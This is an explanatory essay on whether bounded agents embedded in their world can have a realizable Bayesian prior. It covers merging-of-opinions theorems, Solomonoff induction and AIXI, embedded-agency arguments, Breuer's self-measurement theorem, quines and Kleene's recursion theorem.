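# Why bounded agents inside a larger world cannot have a realizable prior

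## What is a realizable prior, and what depends on having one?

A Bayesian learner in an unknown environment starts with a collection of descriptions of how the environment might work and gives each one a probability. As observations come in, the descriptions that predicted them well gain probability and the others lose it. The standard theorems showing that this method arrives at the truth assume that the true description was in the collection from the start, with a probability above zero. Computer scientists call this assumption realizability.

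Assuming realizability is usually harmless for a statistician studying coins or dice. It is harder to defend for a learner that has to predict the physical world, because that world contains the learner itself, along with people and machines that may be just as complicated. Many researchers therefore argue that no physically built reasoner can have a realizable prior. How much this would matter depends on which guarantees require realizability.

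### Definitions

Suppose a learner receives a sequence of observations from its environment. A hypothesis is a rule $\mu$ that gives a probability $\mu(x)$ to every finite sequence $x$ the learner might see. The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses to which the learner initially gives nonzero probability. The prior is the list of those initial probabilities, or weights, written $w(i)$ for hypothesis $\mu_i$. Brittany Gelb notes in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that, by the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory, an agent cannot treat every conceivable environment as possible.

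To make forecasts, the learner averages its hypotheses by weight. The average is the Bayesian mixture:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w(i)\,\mu_i(x)$$

After seeing $x$, the learner assigns probability $\xi(xa)/\xi(x)$ to the next observation being $a$, and updates the weight of hypothesis $i$ from $w(i)$ to the posterior weight $w(i)\,\mu_i(x)/\xi(x)$.

A prior is realizable if it gives non-zero probability, however small, to the environment that actually produces the observations. A prior that gives the true environment zero probability is misspecified, and no evidence can correct it, because updating multiplies the old probability by some factor and zero times anything is zero. When the prior is over another player's strategy, game theorists call a realizable prior one that contains a grain of truth. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, an informal survey of the problems facing agents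 that are part of their own environment, point out that realizability is usually a technical convenience in machine learning but a demanding requirement in games.

### What realizability guarantees

Every term in the mixture is at least zero, so the whole sum can never be smaller than one of its terms:

$$\xi(x) \ge w(i)\,\mu_i(x) \quad \text{for every sequence } x$$

Mathematicians say that the mixture dominates each of its members. If the prior is realizable, the true environment is one of those members, so the learner always assigns what actually happens at least $w(i)$ times its true probability, where $w(i)$ is the prior weight on the true environment.

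Suppose, for example, that the true environment produces a fixed string of zeros and ones, and the learner always guesses the symbol it considers more probable. When it guesses wrong, it has given the actual symbol a probability of at most one half, so each mistake at least halves $\xi(x)$. Domination keeps $\xi(x)$ at or above $w(i)$, the weight of the true hypothesis. Leike (2016) shows in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the learner can therefore make at most $\log_2(1/w(i))$ mistakes. With a starting weight of one in a million, it makes at most 19 mistakes, even if the string is infinite.

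For environments that involve chance, the central result is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. If the mixture dominates the true environment $\mu$, then with probability 1 the learner's probabilities for all future events converge uniformly to the true ones. That is, the largest gap between the learner's probability and the true one, over all future events, shrinks to zero. These events include statements about the whole infinite future, such as "no white raven will ever appear".

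The proof follows the ratio $Z(x) = \mu(x)/\xi(x)$ as the sequence grows. By domination this ratio never exceeds $1/w(i)$. By the learner's own lights, its expected value after the next observation equals its present value, and a bounded quantity with that property must settle down to a limit. (The limit is above zero with probability 1 if $\mu$ is the truth.) Now take any continuation $y$ of the observed sequence $x$. A line of algebra gives

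$$\frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{\xi(y \mid x)} = \frac{Z(xy)}{Z(x)}$$

so the true forecast and the learner's forecast for $y$ differ by exactly the factor by which $y$ would move the ratio. Once the ratio has settled, hardly any probability remains on continuations that would move it much, and the two forecasts have to agree.

The theorem doesn't give a rate at which opinions merge. In a simulation from QuantEcon's lecture notes on the theorem, *Merging of Opinions*, one forecaster starts by putting a coin's chance of heads at 1/9 and another puts it at 8/9. The simulation draws each coin's bias from the first forecaster's prior, so the theorem applies. After 2,000 flips, the average gap between the two forecasters' forecasts of future flips was still 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

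For an agent that acts, the convergence holds only "on policy", where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. An agent that keeps to one policy comes to predict correctly what happens under that policy, but it may stay wrong forever about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

### What holds on every sequence

One guarantee needs no assumption about the truth at all. It concerns log loss, a standard score for probabilistic forecasts. A forecaster who gives probability $p$ to what then happens incurs a loss of $-\log_2 p$ bits: one bit for a probability of one half, two bits for a quarter, nothing for certainty in the right outcome. Summed over a sequence $x$, the mixture's loss is $-\log \xi(x)$. Domination then gives, in one line,

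$$-\log \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log\big(w(i)\,\mu_i(x)\big) \;=\; -\log \mu_i(x) \;-\; \log w(i)$$

The mixture's total loss exceeds that of any member $i$ by at most $-\log w(i)$. If a hypothesis has a starting weight of 1/1024, the mixture's total loss is at most ten bits more than that hypothesis's, however long the sequence is.

The true environment does not appear in that line, so Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, states the bound for each outcome sequence without attaching probabilities. The sequence may come from a source unlike anything in the class. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and the posterior as the learner's trust in them. The learner shifts trust towards whichever expert has predicted best, quickly enough that it never does much worse overall than any of them.

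The bound only compares the mixture with the hypotheses in its class, so if they all predict badly, the mixture may too.

### A coin that defeats the learner

Gelb illustrates this with a learner who watches coin flips. The learner takes the flips to be independent, with some unknown bias, and considers all biases equally likely. Its probability that the next flip is heads is then given by Laplace's rule of succession:

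$$\frac{\text{heads so far} + 1}{\text{flips so far} + 2}$$

If the coin has a fixed bias, the rule's forecast converges to that bias. Gelb counts the prior as well specified in this case, though the definition needs some loosening because a prior spread evenly over a continuum gives every single bias a probability of zero. QuantEcon's notes show that forecasts of the next flip still converge to the truth, but forecasts of the whole infinite future never do. If the coin's bias is 0.65, for example, the share of heads tends to exactly 0.65 with probability one, but the learner gives that event probability zero.

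Next, suppose the outcomes alternate between heads and tails. No hypothesis in the class describes this pattern, and the learner will never notice it. Its forecast converges to one half, which is the best approximation in the class and one that Gelb considers reasonable.

Her last sequence also comes from a deterministic rule. It is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, each run twice as long as the one before. The table gives the learner's state at the end of each run.

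| Run | Outcome | Length | Heads so far | Tails so far | Probability that the next flip repeats this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 2 | tails | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 3 | heads | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| 4 | tails | 8 | 5 | 10 | 11/17 = 0.65 |
| 5 | heads | 16 | 21 | 10 | 22/33 = 0.67 |
| 6 | tails | 32 | 21 | 42 | 43/65 = 0.66 |

At the end of every long run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that is about to stop appearing. In the sixth run, it still gives heads a higher probability than tails for the first 11 of 32 tails, and in later runs the error lasts for about the first third. Because the runs keep doubling, the stretches of error grow without limit, reaching about 175,000 flips in the twentieth run. The forecast swings between roughly 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

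The log-loss guarantee holds throughout. With a continuum of biases there is no single weight $w(i)$, but a similar calculation shows that after $n$ flips the learner's loss exceeds that of the best fixed bias by at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits. Over the first 63 flips, Laplace's rule loses about 60.6 bits, close to the 57.9 lost by the best fixed bias in hindsight, one third heads. A forecaster who knew the pattern would have lost nothing. One who ignored the data and answered "one half" every time would have lost 63 bits, so the learner's observations reduced its loss by only about 2.4 bits.

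### What may fail under misspecification

Demski and Garrabrant list problems that a learner can have without realizability, even if its predictive loss is bounded. Its posterior can oscillate forever. Its probabilities may be poorly calibrated, so that events it rates at 80% do not happen 80% of the time. Its estimates of simple statistics such as a mean can be arbitrarily bad, as can its estimates of latent variables, which it infers but never observes. It may also fail to identify what causes what.

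A small example shows several of these at once. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a fair coin and a learner with only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.2 and that it is 0.8. Both are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. In 100 flips of a fair coin, a surplus of ten heads or ten tails is ordinary. Ten surplus heads multiply the odds by $4^{10}$, so a learner that began at even odds becomes convinced, at about a million to one, that the chance of heads is 0.8.

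More flips make the learner more certain but not more accurate, because the typical surplus grows with the square root of the number of flips. The surplus also changes sign infinitely often, and the learner's certainty switches to the other hypothesis each time. This illustrates a 1966 result by the statistician Robert Berk, cited in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010), that the posterior can alternate forever between wrong hypotheses that tie for closest to the truth. The learner in the example is badly calibrated, since it forecasts heads at 80% when heads come up half the time, and it is wrong about the latent variable, the bias. Yet its total log loss is within one bit of that of the better of its two hypotheses. That loss averages roughly 1.3 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for someone who always forecasts heads at 50%.

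Grünwald and van Ommen note that the problem goes away if the class contains every bias from 0.2 to 0.8. That range includes the truth, so this fix restores realizability, but it requires knowing roughly where the truth lies. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review of the statistical literature, reports that collecting more data generally does not remove the effect of a wrong model, although it does reduce the influence of a poorly chosen prior within a finite parametric model.

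Misspecification can also make causal conclusions wrong, for a related reason. The log-loss bound covers only forecasts of observations, so two hypotheses that posit different causes but make the same forecasts receive the same score. Misspecification doesn't always do damage, though. Gelman and Shalizi, who hold that statistical models are in reality always false, say its effect on the quantities a scientist cares about can range from non-existent to profound.

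### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

If trouble comes from leaving the truth out, an obvious response is to make the hypothesis class enormous. Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known way of doing this in 1964. Take a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealized computer that can run any program, and feed it a random program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The Solomonoff prior gives a sequence $x$ the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$:

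$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and the sum includes only minimal programs, leaving out any that extend another one on the list. A ten-bit program contributes about a thousandth and a twenty-bit program about a millionth, so shorter explanations get more weight.

The same prior can be written as a Bayesian mixture in which a hypothesis's weight halves for every extra bit in its shortest description. The mixture includes every computable probability rule, although $M$ itself is not computable. By the log-loss bound, the total loss of $M$ on any sequence exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most about the length of that predictor's shortest program, plus a constant. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a reasoner with this prior can be understood as competing with every computable way of predicting the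 world, which is a weaker commitment than assuming that the world is computable.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, turns this kind of prediction into action. At each step the agent chooses an action $a$ and receives a percept, made up of an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. At step $k$, with a planning horizon at step $m$, AIXI chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

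The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of every program $q$, of length $\ell(q)$, that would turn the actions into exactly those percepts. The bracket is the total reward from now until the horizon. The alternating sums and maxima average over the possible percepts and pick the best action at each step, assuming that later actions will also be the best available.

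The bound on AIXI's predictions holds without realizability, but it does not guarantee good actions. To choose well, an agent has to estimate what would follow from actions it never takes, and a bound on its forecasts of what it did observe does not limit the error in those estimates. Demski and Garrabrant report that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all require the true environment to be in the class, and that nobody knows whether AIXI performs well otherwise.

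The results that assume realizability are fairly modest. If the environment is drawn at random from the Solomonoff prior, AIXI obtains the highest possible expected reward, but this is nearly true by definition. Leike uses the Blackwell-Dubins theorem to prove that, for any true environment in the class, a Bayesian agent's estimate of its policy's value converges to the actual value, but the policy may still be a bad one. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI does not come to act optimally in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers had conjectured it would.

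Realizability is not enough by itself to make an agent act well, because the agent may explore too little. Leike describes "dogmatic" priors, which give every computable environment nonzero probability but can still lock AIXI into an arbitrary computable policy, provided that the policy's rewards do not get too close to zero. In a game that pays for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can leave AIXI getting one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. An agent using it picks an environment at random from its posterior, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again. Leike proves that the expected value of this policy converges to the optimum if the true environment is in the class. The positive results about action therefore still depend on realizability.

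### Bounded and embedded agents

A bounded agent has limited memory and computing time for each decision. Every computer and brain is bounded, whereas AIXI has to weigh infinitely many programs before each move.

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it predicts and acts on. According to Demski and Garrabrant, such an agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as its surroundings.

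AIXI has none of these features. Its formula treats the agent and the environment program as separate, with only actions and percepts passing between them. Demski and Garrabrant are therefore less troubled by the possibility that the world is uncomputable than by the agent's size, because AIXI defines rational behaviour only by making the agent far bigger than the environment it has to learn about.

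## What exactly is the argument, and who makes it?

The argument starts from the fact that a physical reasoner is part of its world, so its exact model of that world would have to fit inside one part of that world. Most of the published versions come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, or from people who have worked with it. The versions reach similar conclusions but differ over whether what fails to fit is a description of the world, the computation needed to predict it, or the prediction itself.

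### Alexei and Emmy

The best-known version is a story that Demski and Garrabrant tell about two characters. Alexei, an agent of the same kind as AIXI, is playing a video game that he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He knows how each of these games would respond to any sequence of button presses, so he can be unsure only about which game he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

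Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent, Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. They reason that she must therefore be smaller than her world and unable to store an accurate, detailed model of it. So she cannot store even one valid hypothesis, let alone the large collection that a Bayesian learner starts with.

They also give a reason that concerns only Emmy herself: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." A fully detailed model of the world would include a fully detailed model of Emmy, which would have to be as big as she is.

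Demski and Garrabrant also describe an obstacle other than size: the world can respond to an agent's predictions. They imagine someone mapping the route of an unfinished road while the builders read the map and deliberately build the road somewhere else. A larger sheet of paper would not help this mapmaker. Players who predict each other can end up in the same position, which is why Demski and Garrabrant consider realizability so demanding in games, where the assumption may be inconsistent and not merely unrealistic.

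### Earlier versions

The argument's premise was in print before its conclusion. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) define a measure of intelligence for agents whose computations the environment itself performs. They observe that a real agent cannot have more computing power or memory than its environment has. The prior in their framework belongs to the people who design the agent and choose its first program, so they do not infer that the agent's own prior must leave out the true world.

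Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, objects that this is little help in understanding how an agent inside the world should learn. He notes that Solomonoff's method works by being larger than the environment, and asks whether a smaller, computable version would do better. Suppose a predictor considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits, and runs each for at most $t$ steps between observations. If $l$ is 20 and $t$ is 1,000, there are about a million such programs, and the predictor may need up to a billion steps for each prediction. The predictor is part of its world, so its world also runs for that many steps between observations. But no hypothesis in its class runs for more than 1,000. In Soares's words, the predictor would assign "zero probability to its own existence". A larger $t$ doesn't help, because it lengthens the predictor's own running time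 too.

Soares concludes that an embedded agent has to reason about environments it cannot compute. Later in 2015, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, described a limit that applies even to agents with infinite computing power. The environments AIXI considers cannot contain another system as powerful as AIXI, because each of them is computable, at least in the sense that a program can approximate its probabilities from below, and AIXI is not computable even in that sense. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that if the environment may contain a second AIXI, the true environment may lie outside the first one's hypothesis class, so guarantees that assume realizability do not apply.

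### From size to computation

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician, has stated the argument several times, comparing amounts of computation instead of the sizes that Demski and Garrabrant compare. A task's computational complexity is the amount of some resource, such as running time, that a computer needs to carry it out. Kosoy (2017) remarks in *Forecasting using incomplete models* that a forecaster's computational complexity is always greater than that of any hypothesis it uses. Realizability therefore requires the environment to be computationally simpler than the forecaster.

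The comparison became the starting point for infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning without realizability. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel and Kosoy (2020) reason that if the environment is harder to compute than the learning algorithm, no hypothesis the algorithm has enough computing power to use will describe the environment perfectly. They think a general AI must be in this situation, because its world contains the AI itself and can support even more complex agents. They draw an analogy with Solomonoff's method, which would need a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any program will ever stop, but considers no hypotheses that contain such a device.

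In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, the host Daniel Filan asked Kosoy why an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself. She gave two reasons. First, it would create a paradox, because if somebody tells you what you are about to do, you may do the opposite. Second, an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must be less complex than the agent, which makes the agent too complex to be in its own hypothesis space.

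Kosoy went on to say that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". They hold this belief with probability one, because the weights of their hypotheses add up to one and every hypothesis describes a world that is easy to compute. (Leike's "dogmatic" priors are a different idea, since they make an agent cling to a policy.)

Her later survey, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), argues more cautiously, starting from what an agent can feasibly learn. For a realistic agent to act near-optimally given its prior, each hypothesis must typically have a near-optimal policy that is feasible to compute, which usually implies that the hypothesis is feasible to simulate. Kosoy acknowledges degenerate cases in which the best policy is easy to compute even though simulation is hard. She concludes that one can no longer assume the true environment is in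 the hypothesis class, which is a weaker claim than the 2020 version makes.

### Irreflexivity

The central step acquired a name in 2025, when Gelb called it irreflexivity: an agent cannot specify a hypothesis that has greater computational complexity than the agent itself. She lists four settings in which she thinks this makes realizability fail:

- The real world is too complex for any agent's hypothesis to match.
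- An AI's hardware and source code belong to the environment, where outside forces can alter them. An environment that includes the AI has greater computational complexity than the AI alone.
- An agent that modifies or improves itself needs a model of itself, and this model cannot be perfect.
- Agents that interact build models of one another, and these models cannot all be perfect.

Her example of the last setting involves Omega, a powerful predictor that appears in many decision theory puzzles. If Omega has a perfect model of a man called Bob, then Bob cannot have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob himself.

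The size comparison has spread to research on continual learning, the study of agents that never finish learning. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) represents an agent as an automaton that a larger process simulates within a finite part of its state. The environment must therefore have greater capacity than the agent.

Some related claims still lack a proof. The most direct way to turn AIXI into an embedded agent would be to have a Solomonoff prior predict the agent's own actions as well as its percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers usually assume this approach fails, but that nobody had proved it.

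### The argument in numbered steps

No single source sets out every step. Put together, the published versions amount to this:

1. The agent is a physical part of its world, which holds its memory and carries out its computations.
2. A world is more complex than any agent inside it.
3. An exact hypothesis about a world is at least as complex as that world.
4. An agent can use only hypotheses that are less complex than itself (irreflexivity).
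5. Therefore the agent cannot use an exact hypothesis about its world (from 1 to 4).
6. An agent's prior gives non-zero probability only to hypotheses that the agent can use.
7. Therefore the agent's prior gives its true world a probability of zero, and is misspecified (from 5 and 6).

Step 4 follows Kosoy's wording from 2021. Gelb's wording excludes only hypotheses more complex than the agent, so it allows one that is exactly as complex. Either wording is enough for the argument because, by step 2, the world is strictly more complex than the agent.

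Step 6 requires a hypothesis that the agent can use as well as write down. People can write down equations that they cannot solve, and Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent smaller than its world might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions but work out their consequences only very roughly. They doubt that this counts as knowing the hypothesis in the Bayesian sense. An agent that cannot work out what probability a hypothesis gives to an observation cannot tell how much credence the hypothesis deserves.

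The steps are valid only if "complex" means the same thing in steps 2, 3 and 4. It could mean the memory a description takes up or the time a computation takes, and each reading gives a different argument. The paradoxes about prediction do not compare quantities, so they need separate arguments.

### Four claims behind "too big to fit"

The idea that the world is too big to fit inside the agent therefore covers four separate claims.

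| Claim | What it would prove, if sound | Agents it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot store the world | No hypothesis in the agent's memory describes the world in full detail | Agents with less memory than a full description of their world requires |
| The agent cannot compute the world in time | The agent cannot get exact predictions from a true hypothesis before it has to act, even if it has one in memory | Agents with limited computing time |
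| The agent would contradict itself by predicting the world | For any given agent, some possible worlds defeat its forecasts, whatever its memory and speed | All computable agents, and also uncomputable ones such as AIXI if their world can react to their exact forecasts |
| The agent cannot model agents that model it | When agents predict one another, at least one of them lacks a true hypothesis about the others | Computable agents that predict by simulating each other, and AIXI when it faces another AIXI |

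The storage claim would apply even to an infinitely fast agent if its memory were small. Demski and Garrabrant rely on it when they say Emmy cannot store a single valid hypothesis. An obvious reply is that a short program can produce output much longer than itself, and some programs print their own full source code.

Soares's predictor illustrates the claim about time. It can easily store short programs, and its only difficulty is the number of steps it needs to run them all. The claim does not apply to AIXI, which has no time limit. One reader of Gelb's essay objected that a learner may be able to find out which hypothesis is true without simulating any of them.

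Orseau and Ring give an early argument related to the claim about self-contradiction. For any agent, they describe an environment that contains the agent's code and always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. No agent can therefore do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. This type of argument shows that a hostile environment is possible for each agent, but we need a further premise to show that the actual world is hostile in this way.

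Mutual modelling can be a problem even in a very small world. In Kosoy's example in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Alice simulates Bob, who is simulating Alice, so Alice enters an infinite loop. Both could be short programs with nothing else around them. Kosoy said in a 2022 interview on AXRP that when several agents try to predict each other, they cannot all be realizable with respect to one another. This leaves open whether Alice or Bob is wrong, since Alice may have a true hypothesis about Bob as long as Bob lacks one about Alice.

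The claims about self-contradiction and mutual modelling do not apply to some idealized agents. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a predictor with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. The oracle may answer at random when any fixed answer would contradict itself. This predictor belongs to its own hypothesis class, so irreflexivity does not hold for every conceivable agent.

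## Is a part of the world always too small to describe the whole?

An agent's memory might hold a full description of its world, contrary to the storage claim. We can show by counting that the agent cannot keep a separate record for every state the world might be in, but a rule that generates those states can be far shorter than the states themselves. The rule can generate the agent along with everything else.

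### Counting states

A memory of $n$ bits can be in $2^n$ states. Suppose everything outside the memory takes another $m$ bits to specify. The whole world then has $2^{n+m}$ possible states, and each memory state is compatible with $2^m$ of them. For example, an agent with 3 bits of memory in an 8-bit world has 8 memory states for 256 world states, so each memory state has to stand for 32 world states.

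This is decisive under the definition of modelling in *distilling the internal model principle*, an essay on a theorem from control theory. Let $\alpha_B$ be the rule that takes system $B$ from one state to the next, and $\alpha_A$ the corresponding rule for system $A$. Then $A$ models $B$ if there is a map $\gamma$ from states of $B$ to states of $A$ such that

$$\alpha_A(\gamma(x)) = \gamma(\alpha_B(x)) \quad \text{for every state } x \text{ of } B$$

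and $\gamma$ never sends two different states of $B$ to the same state of $A$. The equation means that the model stays in step with whatever it models. If $B$ is a finite world and $A$ is only a part of it, $A$ has fewer states than $B$, so no such map exists.

The argument works only if the world is finite. An infinite part can have as many states as an infinite whole, just as the even numbers can be paired one-to-one with all the whole numbers.

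It also concerns every state the world might be in, whereas an agent only has to describe the one it is in. Suppose a world has 3 bits of memory and 3 bits outside, and the memory is a copy of the outside. Anyone who knows this can read the state of the whole world from the memory alone. For example, if the memory is 101, so is the outside. This works in 8 of the 64 possible states. An agent with less memory than the rest of its world cannot do the same for every possible outside, though it may succeed when the outside has a pattern it can compress.

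### Breuer's theorem

Physicists and philosophers have studied the same limit as a question about measurement. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the system changes deterministically.

Whatever an observer knows about the whole system has to be reflected in the observer's own state. If two states of the whole leave the observer in the same state, the observer cannot tell them apart. Breuer showed that at least one such pair always exists. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) calls the classical case obvious, because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the system it belongs to.

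In the quantum case, Breuer concluded that observers cannot measure the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen correlations between themselves and an outside system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Quantum Mechanics* applies the theorem to cosmology. Nobody can observe the universe from outside, so a quantum state of the universe that included all the correlations between its parts would contain information that no observer could obtain.

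*Undecidable classical properties of observers* reaches a similar result without relying on counting. It starts from the question of how an observer could know that its own observations are perfect. Being a perfect observer of some property is itself a property of the observer, and the paper proves that the observer cannot also observe this second property perfectly. Therefore, no observer can know its own state completely.

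These theorems limit what an agent can find out, not what its prior can include. A Bayesian learner that cannot tell two states apart can still give both a positive probability, which is all realizability requires.

### Why a part can be harder to describe than the whole

Commenters in online discussions of the argument have objected to the step from "the agent is part of the world" to "the agent is smaller than the world". A part takes up less space than the whole, but its shortest description is not necessarily shorter than the whole's.

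A program of a few lines can print all $2^{1000}$ strings of 1,000 bits. There are fewer than $2^{990}$ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that short. Specifying a single string therefore usually takes far more information than generating all of them.

The objection also applies to Demski and Garrabrant's remark that an agent can't fit inside its own head. If a description of the world had to contain a full copy of itself, it would need endless copies within copies, but programmers have known for decades how to avoid this regress.

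### A program that prints itself

A quine is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file. Here is one in the programming language Python:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the program under the name `s`. In the template, `%r` marks a hole, `\n` a line break and `%%` a single percent sign. The second line fills the hole with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The quoted template reproduces the first line, and the rest of the template reproduces the second.

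The program avoids a regress by storing only an incomplete version of its text and an instruction for completing it. It uses the stored string twice, once as the template to fill in and once as the quoted text that fills it.

A small change makes the program describe a world around itself:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint("." * 10**6 + s %% s + "." * 10**6)'
print("." * 10**6 + s % s + "." * 10**6)
```

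This prints a million dots, then its own source code, then another million dots. If we think of the output as a world with the program in the middle, then fewer than 100 characters in that world exactly describe all of its two million characters, including themselves. The same method works for more varied surroundings if a program short enough to fit between them can generate them.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

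The logician Stephen Kleene proved that this trick is available for any computation. Number all programs, and write $T^e(x)$ for the output of program $e$ on input $x$. Kleene's second recursion theorem states that for any computable function $Q(x, y)$ there is a program $e$ such that

$$T^e(x) = Q(x, e) \quad \text{for all } x$$

In other words, someone writing a program may assume that it has access to its own complete text. A quine is the case where $Q(x, y)$ is simply $y$. The proof, as Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, presents it, comes down to three steps:

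1. Define an editing operation $S$. Given a program $t$ that takes two inputs, $S(t)$ is the program that takes one input $x$ and runs $t$ on the pair $(t, x)$. The operation only rewrites text, so it always finishes.
2. Write a program $k$ that, on inputs $t$ and $x$, computes $Q(x, S(t))$.
3. Let $e = S(k)$.

Running $e$ on $x$ then means running $k$ on the pair $(k, x)$, so

$$T^e(x) = T^k(k, x) = Q(x, S(k)) = Q(x, e)$$

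The program $k$ corresponds to the template in the quine, and $S$ corresponds to filling the hole in a template with the template itself.

### A computer that simulates its own universe

David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, used this theorem to ask whether a computer could simulate the universe that contains it. The apparent obstacle is that the simulation would have to include the computer, which is running a simulation that includes the computer, and so on. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) concludes from this recursion that no computer, however powerful, could simulate its own universe.

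Wolpert models a universe as a finite environment and a computer whose memory can grow by any finite amount, as often as necessary. Time passes in discrete steps. A function $g(t, w_0, n_0)$ gives the state of the whole universe at time $t$ if the environment starts in state $w_0$ and the computer starts with program $n_0$. He assumes that this function is computable and that the computer can run any program.

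Now choose a future time $\Delta t$. Applying the recursion theorem to $g$ yields a program $n^*$ with

$$T^{n^*}(w_0) = g(\Delta t, w_0, n^*) \quad \text{for every } w_0$$

If the computer starts with $n^*$ and receives the initial state of the environment, it will eventually stop and output the state of the entire universe at time $\Delta t$, including its own state. There is also a procedure that constructs $n^*$ and always finishes.

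The computer produces an exact record of its universe's past, because its answer always arrives after the moment it describes. If it had finished by time $\Delta t$, its memory at $\Delta t$ would have to contain a description of the environment at $\Delta t$ and a description of that same memory. The memory would then be a finite string made up of itself and something more, which is impossible because no finite string is longer than itself.

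Some ways of meeting the definition look like cheating. In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer only counts until $\Delta t$ and then works out what the environment was doing in the meantime. The computer can easily reconstruct its own earlier state because it was just counting. He then gives a version in which the computer never idles. It calculates the state of the universe at one moment, then the state of the universe at the moment that calculation finished, and so on, always lagging behind.

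The result shows that an exact simulation can include the simulator, so the regress alone doesn't prove that a part can't describe the whole. But it doesn't show that a small part of a universe can simulate the rest. Wolpert's computer first receives the complete state of its environment, so it needs enough memory to hold that state. In the version that never idles, its records also keep getting longer. He claims only that self-simulation is logically possible, and leaves open whether our universe meets his assumptions.

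### Records and laws

A hypothesis only has to assign probabilities to observations, not record the world's state. A million flips of a fair coin take about a million bits to record, but "each flip comes up heads with probability one half" is a complete and exactly true hypothesis about them.

In a deterministic world, what happens depends on both the law and the initial state. Suppose specifying the initial state takes $k$ bits, more than the agent can store. The agent can still hold the hypothesis that the world follows this law from an initial state chosen by $k$ tosses of a fair coin. That hypothesis averages over all $2^k$ initial states, including the true one, so it gives every observation sequence at least $2^{-k}$ times its true probability. It therefore dominates the true environment, which is all the Blackwell-Dubins theorem requires.

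The prior is still realizable, but the bound on the agent's errors is weaker. The agent's total log loss may exceed that of the exact hypothesis by up to $k$ bits, so the bound is of no practical use if $k$ is larger than the number of bits the agent will ever observe.

The numbered argument set out earlier needs "complex" to mean the same thing throughout, but neither of these two meanings makes both premises true in general. If a thing's complexity is the number of bits in a full record of its state, a finite world is more complex than any agent inside it, but an exact hypothesis about the world can be much simpler than the world. If complexity is the length of the shortest exact description, no exact hypothesis can be simpler than the world, but the world may be simpler than the agent.

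### The big world hypothesis

Researchers in continual learning call the size comparison the "big world hypothesis", which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton put forward in 2024. On this view, an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution to its problem, in which case it should keep adjusting an approximate solution as its circumstances change.

Earlier studies imposed this limit by hand, restricting an agent's memory or computing power. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Alex Lewandowski and colleagues derive the limit from the agent's place in the world. They define a universal-local environment as one that can carry out any computation and in which every small piece follows the same local rule, so what happens next in a piece depends only on that piece and its immediate surroundings.

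One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that are each either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. People have built a universal computer inside this grid, so it can simulate an agent of any finite capacity.

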